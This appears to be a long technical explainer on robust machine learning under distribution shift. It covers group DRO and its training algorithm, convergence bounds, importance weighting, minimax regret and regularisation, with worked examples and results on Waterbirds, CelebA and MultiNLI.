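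The paper's experiments on Colored MNIST are consistent with this. The researchers made the training environments differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour, and V-REx beat IRM in every case. They then tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for colours, while IRM never did. So V-REx can use differences in the mix that IRM does not, but most settings failed for both methods.

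### When the premises fail

The first premise follows from how an average works, although resampling or reweighting the data can change the shares. The other two premises can be false, and so can the assumption that losses are the same on training and new cases.

If rare examples still make up 5% of cases after deployment, A's average loss remains 0.015 lower than B's, and the average is the right target for anyone who wants a low average loss. Protecting against a shift that never happens worsens average performance, a trade-off that Duchi and Namkoong (2018) acknowledge in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their method minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. In their experiments, it usually did better on difficult cases and moderately worse on average. They also note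 that the method is not guaranteed to beat ERM unless the actual shift is the worst case.

A low average may not be the only aim. Duchi and Namkoong mention medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicles, where failures on unusual inputs can do serious harm, and speech recognition that works poorly for people with minority accents. In such cases B might be preferable even if the rare share never rises, but that would be a judgement about which errors matter most and would not depend on the dilution argument's premise about shares.

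The premise about trade-offs fails if one model is best on every mode. Suppose training could also produce model C, with a loss of 0.1 on common cases and 0.4 on rare ones. Its average loss is 0.115, well below those of A and B, and it would stay below both at any rare share strictly between 0% and 100%. The small weight on rare cases does no harm here, because neither A nor B has a lower loss on them than C.

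Whether a model like C exists depends partly on capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, give the clearest evidence of a trade-off. They trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences with the correct details. The biographies' share of the training text had a threshold effect:

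- A model with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies, remembered almost nothing when their share was between 10% and 25%. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%.
- A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With a share of 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still had an accuracy near zero. Too little exposure to the biographies therefore does not explain the models' failure.

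Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity does best by using each unit of capacity where it reduces the average loss most. Remembering a biography reduces that loss more when biographies make up a larger share of the text, so below some share the model does better to use all its capacity on web text. The 5.9% threshold in the worked example is similar, since a small change in the share there changes which model has the lowest average. Larger models had lower thresholds, which also fits the explanation, since they have more capacity to spare.

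The experiment only partly supports the dilution argument. Biographies are collections of unrelated facts, so a model has to memorise each one, whereas a rare disease or image style usually has a pattern that a model can learn from fewer examples. However, Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for calculating the slope between two points, so the effect is not limited to memorising facts. The total share is also not the only factor, because models remembered more biographies when some were randomly discarded so that the rest appeared more often. Finally, the thresholds were shares of 30% or more, which gives little indication of where the threshold would be for any other rare mode.

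Giving hard cases more weight also does not always improve the model's performance on them. If the labels of the rare cases are mostly noise, every model may have a high loss on them, and the extra weight would only make the model worse on the rest. V-REx has this problem because, as its designers acknowledge, it cannot distinguish a model that has learned too little from data that are inherently noisy. It can push a model towards equally bad predictions everywhere, and it did poorly in their simulations where the amount of noise varied.

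The remaining assumption, that training losses match losses on new cases, fails for many neural networks. A large network may interpolate, meaning it fits its training data almost perfectly. Suppose A and B both reach a loss of 0.001 on every training case, common or rare, while their losses on new cases stay as in the table. A and B then have equal training averages, maximum risks over environments and V-REx objectives. Wang and colleagues make the same observation about group DRO, noting that when training loss is near zero, the worst group's loss and the average loss are both already minimal.

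Waterbirds is such a case, since a model can reach 100% training accuracy on it, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. A network that does so has fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, despite their 1.2% weight. The small weight may have influenced which features the network learned early in training, but the final model makes no errors on those images, so none were traded for a lower average. A 40% error on new images of the same kind must then come mainly from the generalisation gap.

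## Group DRO: minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO minimises the training loss of the worst group instead of the average training loss. In the earlier example, it selects model B, which does better on the rare cases, no matter how small their share of the training data is. The method needs a group label for every training example, but the trained model predicts from the input alone.

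### The objective

Distributionally robust optimisation in general starts from a set of distributions that the test data might follow, and minimises the highest expected loss over that set. A very broad set can make a model guard against implausible distributions at the expense of plausible ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore allow only mixtures of the groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \right\}$$

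Here $m$ is the number of groups, $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $q_g$ is the group's share of the test data. For Waterbirds, the set includes the skewed training mix, the more balanced test mix, and a mix made up only of waterbirds on land. It excludes changes within a group, such as a switch from gulls to puffins.

If $R_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$. Group DRO minimises the highest value that this average can take:

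$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number when that number has all the weight. Suppose four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5. Equal weights give a loss of 0.65, and moving weight from the other groups to the last one raises the loss until it reaches 1.5. Geometrically, the possible weights form a simplex (a triangle if there are three groups), and a linear function on a simplex has its maximum at a corner, where one group has all the weight. If several groups tie for the highest loss, any mixture of them also gives the maximum.

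A model with a worst-group loss of 0.4 therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.4 on every mixture of the groups, so nobody has to forecast the proportions after deployment. This guarantee concerns the expected loss, which is unknown. In training, group DRO uses each group's average loss on its $n_g$ training examples instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

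A group's size affects only its own average loss. The group of 56 waterbirds on land and the group of 3,498 landbirds on land each contribute one average to the maximum.

Sagawa and colleagues credit this objective to two earlier papers. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu and colleagues, 2018) used it for changes in label proportions, and *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren and colleagues, 2019) used it for changes in the mix of text sources. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large networks that can fit their training data perfectly, and added a training algorithm with a proof of convergence.

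### The algorithm

The obvious way to minimise a maximum is to find the worst group at each step and train on it alone. Oren and colleagues' algorithm does this using running estimates of the group losses, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. All groups start with the same weight, $1/m$, and each step of training has four parts:

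1. Draw a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and then an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the example's loss times a step size $\eta_q$: $\;q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, scaled by the group's new weight and a learning rate $\eta_\theta$: $\;\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$.

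Suppose there are two groups, one common and one rare, with weights of 0.5 each. The algorithm draws an example from the rare group with a loss of 2.0, and $\eta_q$ is 0.5. The rare group's weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.5 \times 2.0} \approx 1.36$, while the common group's weight is still 0.5. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.86, gives about 0.27 for the common group and 0.73 for the rare one. The parameter step then uses 0.73 times the gradient for the rare example.

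If the next draw is a common example with a loss of 0.1, the weights only move to 0.28 and 0.72. After five draws from each group at these losses, the rare group would have 99% of the weight. In practice its loss should fall as the model trains on it, which slows the growth of its weight. If another group then has a higher loss, that group's weight starts to catch up.

The step size determines how quickly this happens. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* used a step size of 0.1, with which the first draw would have changed the weights only to 0.45 and 0.55.

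Drawing the groups with equal probability gives a rare group as many updates as a common one. Sagawa and colleagues also used small batches instead of single examples in their experiments, and added momentum, which carries over part of the previous parameter step. The running time was within 5% of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data, because computing the losses and gradients takes most of the time in both.

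A variant draws examples from the whole training set and corrects for group size in the gradient. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) multiply each example's gradient by $q_g n / n_g$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. With equal group weights on Waterbirds, this factor is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land. But about 22% of random batches of 128 images would contain no waterbirds on land, so the updates for that group would be noisy.

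The large factors are a particular problem for the paper's subject, differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. It does so partly by shortening gradients that exceed a maximum length, which can undo the extra weight on a small group. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues therefore make each group's share of a batch equal to its weight and adjust the maximum length to match.

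### How fast it converges

Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound for the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the difference between the worst-group loss of a model with these averaged parameters and the lowest worst-group loss that any parameters could achieve. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2m\,\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}}\,\sqrt{D^2 G^2 + L^2 \log m},$$

where $D$, $G$ and $L$ are upper limits on the size of the parameter vector, the gradient and the loss.

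Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies the number of steps needed for the same bound by between 256 and 768, depending on which of the two terms under the last square root is larger. The factor $m$ arises because each group is drawn in only one step out of $m$. An unbiased estimate of all the group losses from a single draw has to multiply the observed loss by $m$ and set the other losses to zero, which makes it very noisy.

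Other algorithms depend less on the number of groups. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, compare the number of examples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-group loss:

| Method | Order of examples needed |
|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm | $m^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ |
| One example from every group at each step | $m \log m / \epsilon^2$ |
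| One example from one group at each step, with a bandit algorithm for the weights | $m \log m / \epsilon^2$ |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | $m / \epsilon^2$ |

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, here the groups, and learns the outcome only of the one it chose. Another method, from Carmon and Hausler (2022), limits the size of very large gradients when updating the weights and reaches the same order. All three alternatives are within a factor of $\log m$ of the lower limit that Soma and colleagues proved in 2022. The improvement matters little with the four or six groups of the standard datasets, but it could matter with hundreds.

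These upper bounds all assume that the loss is a convex function of the parameters, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Logistic regression satisfies this condition but deep networks do not, so the bounds don't apply to the networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, although they report that the algorithm behaved well there. For non-convex losses, the usual guarantee is much weaker: the algorithm reaches a nearly stationary point, where small changes to the parameters or weights bring almost no improvement, but this point need not be close to the best solution. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) surveys algorithms with this kind of guarantee.

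When the algorithm reuses a fixed training set, the bound also applies only to the training loss. A fast algorithm can therefore find a model that has a low training loss on every group but does badly on new examples from one of them.

### Whether fixed weights would do as well

A simpler alternative is to choose the group weights in advance and minimise the weighted average loss, a method called importance weighting. In the example with models A and B, any weight above 5.9% on the rare cases would select B, the same model that group DRO selects.

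Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the losses are convex and some further technical conditions hold, a model with the lowest worst-group loss also has the lowest average loss on some fixed mixture of the groups. But the correct weights for this mixture can be hard to guess. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its losses on two groups are $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta - 1)^2$.

- Group DRO chooses $\theta = 2/3$, where both losses are 0.44.
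- Equal weights lead to $\theta = 0.8$, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16.
- Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 lead to the group DRO solution.

The correct weights depend on how steeply each group's loss changes near the solution, which can't be worked out from the group sizes. Finding these weights amounts to solving the group DRO problem in another form.

For non-convex losses, there may be no suitable weights. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. To see how this can happen, suppose there are three models. One has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, another has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But its weighted average loss is 0.6 for any weights, and at least one of the other two always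 has an average of 0.5 or less, so importance weighting never selects the third.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, doubt that this makes much difference in practice. They show that, even without convexity, a local minimum of the group DRO objective is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, so it can also be a maximum. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar result under an extra condition. In one of Słowik and Bottou's examples, the group losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each plus a very small multiple of $w^2$. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$, but their equal-weight average has a local maximum there, and training on that average would move the parameter away from the solution.

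The usual group DRO algorithms would miss this solution too. Like importance weighting, they take gradient steps on a weighted average of the group losses, but they adjust the weights during training. Słowik and Bottou therefore argue that running such an algorithm is not substantially different in practice from minimising a well-chosen weighted average. They also expect cases like this one to be uncommon in large networks, where earlier measurements found that the loss has only very weak downward curvature in any direction. They call this a safe bet but do not prove it.

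They also prove a converse, which involves a constant $r_g$ for each group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left( R_g(\theta) - r_g \right)$$

Any local minimum of a weighted average is also a local minimum of this problem if each $r_g$ equals the group's loss at that point. Every difference $R_g - r_g$ is then zero, so a nearby model could lower the maximum only by lowering the loss on every group. That would also lower the weighted average, which is impossible close to a local minimum of that average. So a designer who chooses fixed weights is implicitly treating a particular set of group losses as acceptable.

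If this is right, group DRO's main practical advantage is that it finds suitable weights during training. This matters more the further the obvious fixed weights are from the right ones.

### Worst-group accuracy in three comparisons

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and with a method that weights examples in inverse proportion to their group's share of the training data. They implemented these weights by sampling every group equally often. For all three methods, they tried the same regularisation strengths, which control how closely a network fits its training data, and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. Group DRO had one additional setting, an adjustment for group size. The table below gives test accuracies in per cent.

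| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieve most of the improvement over ERM. Group DRO outperforms them by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, about 2.0 and 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, treating the two accuracies as independent. On MultiNLI it outperforms them by 12.9 points, about six standard errors, and fixed weights do slightly worse than ERM. These standard errors account only for the limited number of test examples, not for variation between training runs.

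Fixed weights may fail on MultiNLI because the groups differ so much in size. Only 7% of the training hypotheses contain a negation word, but they make up three of the six groups, so inverse-frequency weighting gives them half the total weight. An entailment example with a negation word counts 44 times as much as one without. Sagawa and colleagues report that this seems to overemphasise the rare group and worsen performance on the others. Group DRO adjusts a group's weight according to its loss instead of its size, so it can give a small group little weight once the model does well on it.

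Group DRO's average accuracy is lower than ERM's by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. These averages weight the groups as in the training data, and ERM is designed to minimise the average loss under that weighting. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 91.4% means that its accuracy is at least 91.4% on any mix of the four groups, whereas ERM's could fall to 63.7%.

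Group DRO can reduce overall accuracy much more when the model is small. Słowik and Bottou trained a linear classifier on artificial data in which two populations need different decision boundaries. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, compared with 83% and 82% for group DRO. If the minority made up 10% of cases, group DRO would reduce overall accuracy from 93% to 83%. It would be more accurate overall than ERM only if the minority made up more than about 37% of cases.

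A later comparison with more tuning found a smaller advantage for group DRO. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and trained with each combination five times. It added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the model identifies toxic online comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. It also tested subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. The table below shows mean worst-group accuracies in per cent.

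| Dataset | ERM | Group reweighting | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Group DRO beats ERM by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds, compared with 27.7 in the earlier experiment, and by 7.2 points on CelebA, compared with 41.1. Most of the change comes from better results for ERM, probably because of the broader search for settings, so much of ERM's apparent weakness on these two datasets may have been due to poor tuning. On MultiNLI the advantage hardly changed, at 10.4 points compared with 11.3.

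The differences between group DRO and the two balancing methods are within the error bars on every dataset except MultiNLI. Without MultiNLI, the average is 81.3% for both group DRO and reweighting, and 82.2% for subsampling. Subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, yet it has the highest score on that dataset. Across the four datasets, it was about seven times as fast to train as group DRO. Balancing the groups is therefore a good first choice, and the evidence for group DRO's changing weights comes mainly from MultiNLI.

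### When the worst group is only the noisiest

A group can have the highest loss because its labels are unreliable or its inputs contain little information. Giving it more weight may then barely reduce its loss. Suppose group one has a loss of 0.61, of which 0.60 is unavoidable, and group two has a loss of 0.55, of which 0.10 is unavoidable. With two possible labels and cross-entropy loss, random errors in about 29% of group one's labels and 2% of group two's would produce these unavoidable losses. Group DRO trains on group one, where the loss can fall by only 0.01, although the loss on group two could fall by 0.45.

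Słowik and Bottou give the example of images from bad cameras. Group DRO would allow a massive drop in performance on all other images for small gains on these.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing groups by their excess loss, or regret, which is the group's loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on that group:

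$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ R_g(\theta) - R_g^* \right], \qquad R_g^* = \min_{\theta'} R_g(\theta')$$

The excess losses in the example are 0.01 and 0.45, so training concentrates on group two. Using excess losses would not change ERM, because subtracting a constant from each group's loss lowers the average by the same amount for every model. In group DRO, the subtraction can change which group has the largest loss. The algorithm above only needs to subtract $R_g^*$ from the loss when updating the weights.

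Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. A model has to estimate both means with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin flip | Excess on the constant | Excess on the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
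| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

An estimate of 0.3 is 0.2 away from both means, while 0.6 is 0.1 away from one and 0.5 away from the other. Group DRO still selects 0.6, because the highest loss is 0.26 for 0.6 and 0.29 for 0.3. Minimax regret selects 0.3 because it leaves out the coin flip's variance of 0.25, which makes up most of both losses and which no estimate can remove.

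Excess loss can also lead to a worse choice, as another of their examples shows. Suppose three models have the following losses:

| Model | Loss on group one | Loss on group two | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects the second model, whose loss is 0.01 lower than the third's on group one but 0.5 higher on group two. Group DRO selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. The problem with minimax regret here is that it compares each model's loss on group one with the first model's loss of zero, and no model that does reasonably well on group two comes close to that.

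Minimax regret also needs an estimate of $R_g^*$ for every group. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a complete ERM problem at each iteration, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of examples. Zhang and colleagues' paper on excess risk gives a method that takes less computation and trains one extra model for each group alongside the main one. At each step it draws an example from every group and updates the group weights using the difference between the main model's loss and that of the group's own model. Early in training these differences are biased, because the groups' own models are still poor. For convex losses, the bias shrinks quickly enough that the method needs nearly as few examples as the best group DRO algorithms.

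More efficient computation does not help if a group has too few examples to show what loss is achievable. If the estimate of $R_g^*$ is too high, the group seems to have less room for improvement than it does, and training neglects it. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, address this problem in medical data, where each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. They estimate each group's best loss by nested cross-validation:

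1. They split the group's training data into several parts and hold one out.
2. They use the remaining parts to choose among several types of model, with a second round of cross-validation, and train the chosen type on all of these parts.
3. They measure its loss on the held-out part, repeat the process for every part, and average the results.
4. They subtract a margin that reflects the uncertainty of the average, and replace any negative result with zero.

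The margin tends to be larger for small groups, so uncertainty increases a small group's estimated excess loss and therefore its weight. If the margin is as large as the estimate, the difference is zero and the method uses the group's raw loss, as group DRO does. An error that is the same for every group has no effect, because it doesn't change which group has the largest excess.

Konti and colleagues report reductions of up to 79% in worst-group loss compared with earlier methods, though reductions this large are not typical. Their system also has a separate input network for each group and a method for sharing information between groups, so the figure does not measure the benefit of excess loss alone.

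Excess loss would make almost no difference on Waterbirds, CelebA or MultiNLI. In these datasets, all examples in a group have the same label, so a model that always predicts that label has a loss close to zero on the group. $R_g^*$ is therefore close to zero for every group, and minimax regret is almost the same as group DRO, even if some of the labels are wrong. Excess loss can make a difference when groups contain several labels, as hospitals and patient groups do.

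Even then, the "unavoidable" part of a loss depends on the data and the type of model. Konti and colleagues prove that recording more tests cannot raise a group's best achievable loss if the model can ignore them, and informative tests can lower it. A group of patients with few tests might therefore have a small excess loss and still receive poor predictions. Słowik and Bottou recommend measuring the best achievable performance on each group before using group DRO. If it is unacceptable for some group, no choice of weights will fix this, and they advise looking for the cause, such as too little data or an unsuitable model.

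## Why small groups are overfitted, and what helps

As the Waterbirds example showed, a network can fit every training example and still do badly on new ones from a small group. The expected loss on group $g$ has two parts,

$$R_g = \hat{R}_g + \delta_g,$$

where $\hat{R}_g$ is the group's average training loss and $\delta_g$ is its generalisation gap. When every $\hat{R}_g$ is near zero, the worst group is simply the one with the largest gap, and the gap does not appear in group DRO's objective.

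### Networks that fit every training example

A very low average training loss guarantees a low training loss on every group. Since losses can't be negative, a group's average loss is at most the overall average multiplied by $n/n_g$. For the 56 waterbirds on land this factor is 86, so if the overall loss is 0.0001, the group's loss is at most 0.0086, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve.

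Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with both objectives until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, then repeated the experiment with two stronger forms of regularisation. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training data | ERM, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
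| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

The results on CelebA and MultiNLI under standard training fit the argument. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both classify almost every training image correctly in every group, but on new images both get only 41.1% of the worst group right. ERM's overall accuracy falls much less, from 100.0% on training images to 94.8% on new ones.

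Waterbirds is an exception. Group DRO reaches 76.9% there and ERM 60.0%, although the paper's text states that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting. If the worst group is the 642 waterbirds on land in both cases, the difference is more than six standard errors, so the limited number of test images does not explain it. One possible explanation is that group DRO draws the groups equally often and emphasises the worst one while the losses are still high, which could affect the features that the network learns. Chance variation between training runs could also contribute. The argument from zero loss shows only that the two objectives no longer distinguish between networks that fit everything, so the two training procedures may still end at different networks.

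### Weight penalties and early stopping

A weight penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the parameters smaller and makes it harder for the network to fit individual examples. The usual $\lambda$ for ResNet50 is 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, and with these penalties neither averaged-risk training nor group distributionally robust optimisation could fit the training data perfectly.

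This restores the trade-off in the earlier example with models A and B. A network that can't fit everything has to make some mistakes, and ERM leads it to make them where they raise the average loss least. ERM's training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7%, and its test accuracy on that group fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO kept its worst-group training accuracy at 97.5% and reached 84.6% on the test data. Its average test accuracy was also higher than ERM's on Waterbirds, at 96.6% against 95.7%, though it was 2.3 points lower on CelebA. So the penalty helps only when combined with an objective that protects the small group, and it does harm with ERM.

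Early stopping ends training after a few epochs, or passes through the data, before the network can fit all the training data. It has a similar effect to the weight penalty, but also works on MultiNLI, where the penalty doesn't. The MultiNLI experiments used BERT, a language network whose default settings include no weight penalty, and adding one gave similar or worse results. In some early-stopping rows, test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, possibly because the training figures are averages over an epoch in which the network was still improving.

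*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* partly supports the need for regularisation. Its best group DRO runs on Waterbirds used a weight penalty of 1.0 and stopped after about 6 of 360 epochs, but its best on CelebA used the weakest penalty tried, 0.0001, and stopped after about 15 of 60 epochs. The best ERM runs on Waterbirds scored 85.5% after about 257 epochs with a penalty of 0.001, so long training does not always produce a gap as large as the one that led to the 60.0%.

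### Adjusting for group size

Regularisation does not make the gaps equal. In the Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. They therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat{R}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

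The constant $C$ stands for the network's capacity to overfit, and they chose it by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Dividing by the square root of the group's size follows the form of standard theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap. For Waterbirds the best value of $C$ was 2:

| Group | Training images | Adjustment with $C$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.062 |
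| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.267 |

The adjustment for the smallest group is $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.267$, which is 0.233 more than for the largest. If landbirds on land have a training loss of 0.25, group DRO with this adjustment keeps prioritising waterbirds on land until their training loss falls below 0.017. Like the subtraction in excess loss, the adjustment is a constant for each group, so it changes only which group counts as the worst.

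The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, removing more than a third of that group's errors, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$ the method overcompensated, and the small groups did better than the large ones. On CelebA the adjustment added only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy hardly changed. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 images, and generalisation gaps varied less between groups than on Waterbirds.

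The adjustment also depends on regularisation. If a network brings all training losses to zero, the smallest group has the largest adjusted loss, but its gradient is also zero, so giving that group more weight has no effect.

### Why weights lose their effect

The same problem affects fixed weights. The mathematics is clearest for a linear classifier with two labels that can separate the training data perfectly. An example's margin $m$ is its score for the correct label, so a larger margin means a more confident correct prediction. The logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. Multiplying the loss by a weight $w$ gives

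$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

Giving an example a weight of $w$ has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\ln w$. Weights in inverse proportion to group size make each waterbird on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land, which is equivalent to reducing its margin by $\ln 62 \approx 4.1$ relative to the landbird's. That is a large reduction when margins are around 5. But once the classifier separates the data, training can always lower the loss further by scaling up all the parameters, so the margins grow without limit while the reduction stays at 4.1. When margins are around 1,000, the reduction makes almost no difference.

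In the limit, training selects the maximum-margin classifier,

$$\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1} \; \min_i \; y_i\,(\theta \cdot x_i),$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. This is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The weights do not appear in the formula, so ERM and any set of fixed positive weights arrive at the same boundary.

Regularisation prevents this because a weight penalty keeps the margins from growing, and early stopping ends training while they are still small. Consistent with this account, Byrd and Lipton (2019), cited by Sagawa and colleagues, found in experiments with neural networks that importance weighting has little effect without regularisation. Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. They also argue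 that a small amount of regularisation is not enough if the network still fits its training data almost perfectly.

### Why networks memorise the small group

The maximum-margin result explains why weights stop mattering, but not why the resulting boundary does badly on the small group. A network could fit every training example and still rely on the bird. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation based on how many examples a network has to memorise.

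One analysis of why small groups are overfitted uses a linear classifier with three kinds of input. A core feature depends on the label, a spurious feature depends on an attribute that usually matches the label, and many noise features are unrelated to either. With enough noise features, each training example has a nearly unique pattern of noise. The classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on its pattern, which corrects the prediction for that example and affects almost no others.

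The classifier can then reach zero training error in two ways. It can use the spurious feature and memorise the minority examples, where that feature points to the wrong label, or it can use the core feature and memorise the examples where noise in that feature gives the wrong answer. The maximum-margin classifier separates the data with the smallest parameters, and memorising more examples requires larger parameters, so training favours the option with fewer examples to memorise.

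Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, 10% of them in the minority, and the core feature is wrong for 16% of examples in every group. For simplicity, suppose also that the spurious feature has no noise and all examples are equally hard to memorise. Using the spurious feature then means memorising 300 examples, while using the core feature means memorising 480, so the classifier uses the spurious feature and fails on new minority examples. If the minority made up 20% of the data, using the spurious feature would mean memorising 600 examples instead of 300, and the classifier would use the core feature.

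The 2020 paper proves a formal version of this for an extreme case. The worst-group error is at least two-thirds if the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data, the spurious feature has very little noise, and there are enough noise features. Without noise features, a classifier trained on such data with inverse-frequency weights can have an error below one-quarter. Waterbirds is far from meeting the 99.95% condition, since its two majority groups contain 95% of the training images.

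Simulations cover less extreme cases. With a 90% majority, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for large ones. Large models did better than small ones when the groups were the same size, and also when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise. The second result supports the view that the spurious features caused the large models' higher error.

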